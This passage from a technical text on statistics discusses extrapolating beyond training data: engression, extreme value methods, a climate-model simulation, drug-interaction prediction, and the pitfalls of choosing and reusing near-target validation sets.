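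Shen and Meinshausen also studied what happens when the noise assumption is wrong. In a simple case where the true function is quadratic, the noise is ordinary and the training data contain only two distinct inputs, engression converges to the straight line through the average outcomes at those inputs. The line is generally wrong at other inputs, but its error is limited.

Their experiments on real data also test ordinary cross-validation outside the support. They took 59 prediction tasks with one input, cut each dataset at five points and trained on each side of the cut in turn, which gave 590 splits. On each split they trained three kinds of neural network with 18 settings. The table shows how often a method's squared error outside the training range was well above that of the best method on the same split. "Average" is the mean error over the 18 settings, and "chosen" is the error of the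 setting that scored best in 10-fold cross-validation.

| Network trained by | Over 30% worse: average | Over 30% worse: chosen | Over twice the error: average | Over twice the error: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engression | 14% | 12% | 2% | 3% |
| Least absolute error | 64% | 22% | 26% | 9% |
| Least squares | 60% | 41% | 21% | 25% |

Cross-validation inside the training range helped the networks trained on absolute error a lot. For the least-squares networks, it reduced moderate failures but slightly increased the most serious ones. The average across settings is easy to beat because a few very bad settings can dominate it. For the least-squares networks, the training method mattered more than tuning, since engression with average settings had far fewer failures than those networks had with settings chosen by cross-validation. Engression did well even though all but one pair of variables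 appeared in both directions, and the noise assumption can hold in both directions only if the relation is linear.

### Regular behaviour in the tails

Extreme value theory adds a third kind of assumption, that the far tail of a distribution has a simpler structure than the middle. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) reviews how statisticians use this assumption to predict at inputs larger than any in the sample.

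One result for classification is that, under suitable conditions, the best prediction for a very large input depends only on its direction, meaning the proportions between its components. Suppose the inputs are two pollutant levels on a common scale, and the task is to predict whether a hospital will issue an alert. When pollution is high enough, doubling both levels does not change the best prediction. An analyst can then train a model on the proportions from the most polluted days and apply it to even more polluted days.

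Progression, a regression method, first transforms the input and the outcome to a common scale. For large inputs, the median outcome on that scale is often close to a straight line, which the analyst can extend. The error stays under control beyond the data, but only up to a limit that depends on the sample size.

These methods suit only the kind of target Engelke and colleagues assume, where training and test data come from the same distribution and the interest is in its rare, large values. A record flood on a familiar river fits this assumption, but a new type of machine does not, because the existing machines would never produce its inputs, however long the analyst collected data.

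Aghbalou, Bertail and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-validation for Extreme Value Analysis*, studied how to validate such models. They measure error only on inputs whose size exceeds a high threshold. If a fraction $\alpha$ of $n$ points lies above it, the error of the cross-validation estimate is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\alpha}}.$$

With 10,000 points and a threshold that 1% exceed, the estimate is about as precise as one from 100 ordinary points.

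The analyst can raise the threshold and see whether the chosen model and its error stay about the same. If they do, the tail may already have reached its simpler form. But each increase leaves fewer points, and eventually too few remain to provide much evidence. Aghbalou and colleagues do not analyze the difference between error above the threshold and error in the limit. They cite earlier work showing that it is small for some standard heavy-tailed distributions, but data cannot establish that the true distribution is one of them.

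### A bend after the last label

A function can follow one pattern throughout the labelled data and another at the target, even if the underlying process stays the same. Suppose a plant's growth rises by one unit per degree up to 30°C and then stays level. The analyst trains on days up to 25°C, validates on days up to 28°C and predicts for 35°C. A straight line fits the validation days perfectly but is five units too high at the target. Adding models that level off doesn't help the analyst choose, because models that level off at 29, 30 and 40°C all fit the validation days equally well.

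Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues found this kind of failure in a more realistic simulation in *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate* (2025). They used a standard type of formula for photosynthesis, which multiplies factors for sunlight, carbon dioxide, leaf cover and weather stress. Some factors level off in extreme weather and others keep growing. The training data covered 1850 to the present at sites on some continents. Four researchers each built a model without knowing which input was which: a linear model, a standard neural network, an attention-based network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step.

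The skill score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. All four models scored above 0.9 in cross-validation and above 0.7 at sites on other continents. Under a future climate, three of the four fell below 0.6.

The other continents were a shifted validation set, but they had a similar climate, so they did not test the direction of shift that mattered. Most of the models responded to their inputs about as strongly as the formula would without its levelling-off, which suggests that they had not learned to level off. The LSTM extrapolated best. Its output has a built-in maximum, so it has to level off somewhere. This design happened to suit the system, but the cross-validation scores gave little reason to prefer the LSTM.

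Validating on the most extreme historical weather might have worked better if enough of it had reached the level part of the curves, but Reimers and colleagues did not test this. Where the labelled data contain no examples of the new pattern, as with the spherical tokamaks, the pattern has to come from knowledge of the system.

### One direction tested, two directions used

A near-target set can also extend the data in one direction while the target extends them in several. Drug trials often test each drug alone before anyone tries a combination. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the doses of two drugs, and compare

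$$e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{x_1+x_2}.$$

The two functions are equal whenever either dose is zero. When both doses are 1, the first gives 4.4 and the second gives 7.4. Validating on higher doses of one drug alone would not reveal this difference, no matter how close those doses are to the ones in the combination.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) uses the idea behind engression to predict the effects of drug combinations from single-drug trials. If the outcome is $e^{x_1+x_2+\eta}$, its spread grows in proportion to its level as either dose rises. This pattern is visible in single-drug trials, and it rules out the first function with ordinary noise added.

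It does not rule out everything. The outcome

$$e^{\eta}\,(e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}-1)$$

has exactly the same distribution as $e^{x_1+x_2+\eta}$ in every single-drug trial, noise included, and still has a median of only 4.4 for the combination (taking the median of $\eta$ as zero). Šola and colleagues' model excludes this possibility by assumption. In their model, noise enters only through terms that combine at least two inputs in a weighted sum. Single-drug data cannot show whether that form is right.

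The same problem affects tuning. Their method has a setting for the number of interaction terms, which they usually fix at one. They note that the effect of this setting is hard to judge from the single-input training data, and that errors on a separate test set are a better guide. Even a few labelled combinations can therefore be more useful than many extra trials of one drug.

### A changed relation between input and outcome

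All the preceding cases keep the covariate shift condition that $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in both domains. If $P(y\mid x)$ changes, near-target data can misrepresent the target even at inputs they cover. Suppose the curve in the polynomial example continues past 1.2 as before, but the instrument used at the target reads 0.9 too high. Outcomes at 1.5 then average 3.51, as they did when the curve bent upwards, and the cubic again has the lower expected error.

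Unlabelled target inputs cannot reveal a change in how the outcome relates to the inputs. For example, a new instrument for recording outcomes does not alter the inputs, so importance weights and all distances between sets of inputs stay the same. Labelled data near the target reveal the change only if it affects them too. An analyst who validates a model in one hospital and uses it in another should therefore check whether both define and record the outcome in the same way.

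A few labels from the target domain can settle questions that no amount of data from elsewhere can. With noise of variance 1, the average of 25 outcomes at $x=1.5$ has a standard error of 0.2, so the gap between 2.61 and 3.51 is 4.5 standard errors. Even when there are too few target labels to train on, they directly test both the model and the assumptions behind choosing it.

### When no candidate can follow the trend

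Near-target validation picks the best candidate on the list, which may still be useless. Suppose the outcome is $2x$ and the training inputs lie evenly between 0 and 10. A regression tree predicts the average outcome in its last group of training points for every larger input. If that group has width $w$, the prediction is $20-w$:

| Model | Prediction beyond 10 | Error at 12 | Error at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
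| Tree, last group 4 wide | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| Tree, last group 1 wide | 19 | 5 | 11 |
| Straight line | $2x$ | 0 | 0 |

Validating at 12 correctly ranks the second tree above the first, and the ranking still holds at 15. If the straight line were not among the candidates, the analyst would see a clear winner and might not notice that every tree fails in the same way. The size of the winner's error is a warning, because it is 5 at an input only two units past the data, while inside the range the same tree is never off by more than about its group's width.

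A simple safeguard is to include candidates that extrapolate in different ways, such as a constant, a straight line and a curve with a ceiling. In Shen and Meinshausen's 590 splits, a forest of regression trees had an error more than 30% above the best method's in 62% of them, compared with 34% for plain linear regression. But the forest's constant predictions never leave the range of past outcomes, which is an advantage if the true function levels off, as in the photosynthesis example.

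An analyst can also use a tree-based model inside the data and replace its predictions outside. Pfister and Bühlmann's method estimates the slopes it needs for its limits using only a model's predictions at the training inputs. In simulations, they applied it to forests, neural networks and support-vector models. The original models' errors differed outside the data, but these differences disappeared once the midpoint of the limits replaced each model's predictions. The extrapolation then depended on the stated assumption instead of on a side effect of the chosen method.

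### Winning by luck

Even when the near-target set ranks models correctly on average, a small one can pick the wrong model by chance. With a true accuracy of 80% and 100 independent validation cases, the standard error of a measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. Near-target cases are often not independent. If they come from ten days with ten cases each, and whether a model is right has a correlation of 0.2 between cases on the same day, the standard error rises to 6.7 points.

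Luck matters more when many candidates are compared. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best score on 100 cases will average about 86%. With 100 such models, it will average about 89%. If a model with a true accuracy of 84% is compared with 50 models at 80%, it will come first only about one time in eight on 100 cases, but about four times in five on 1,000 cases.

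Real candidate models usually make many of the same mistakes, so much of the luck in which cases are sampled cancels when they are compared, as in Wager's analysis. The luck that remains grows with how often exactly one model is right. Suppose the models' true accuracies are 80% and 78%. If exactly one is right on 20% of cases, the better model leads on a sample of 100 cases about 67% of the time. If that share is only 6%, the better model leads about 79% of the time.

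Trying ten times as many candidate models is a smaller problem than having a tenth as much validation data. In the bound that Aghbalou and colleagues prove for choosing among models in extreme regions, the excess error grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but it shrinks with the square root of the number of extreme points.

A better validation score can also fail to bring better accuracy on the target, as it did for most of Zaveri's targets.

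### Using the same near-target set again

Labelled data near the target are usually scarce, so analysts tend to reuse them. They try some models, look at the scores, change the inputs or training method, and test again. Each round passes a little information about those cases into the model, even though the model never trains on them.

An extreme example shows how fast this can happen. Someone makes 100 sets of random guesses, each covering the same 100 cases with yes-or-no outcomes. They see only each set's overall score, not the individual outcomes, and reverse all the guesses in any set that scores below 50%. A majority vote across the sets will then be right on about 79% of those 100 cases and on 50% of new ones.

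Most analysts make changes for better reasons than chance, so the effect is usually weaker. But repeated use of a near-target set creates a second problem, which adding more cases would not fix. The analyst gradually adapts the models to that set's location as well as its noise. In the polynomial example, someone who keeps adjusting models until they fit at 1.2 may end up with one that predicts very well there but has not improved at 1.5.

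The usual remedy is to set aside part of the near-target data and score only the final model on it. But splitting 100 cases in half raises the standard error of each accuracy estimate from 4 to 5.7 points. If some cases are closer to the target than others, the closest make the more informative final test, but the model must then be chosen on cases further away. If the analyst changes the model after seeing the final score, a new test requires newly labeled cases.
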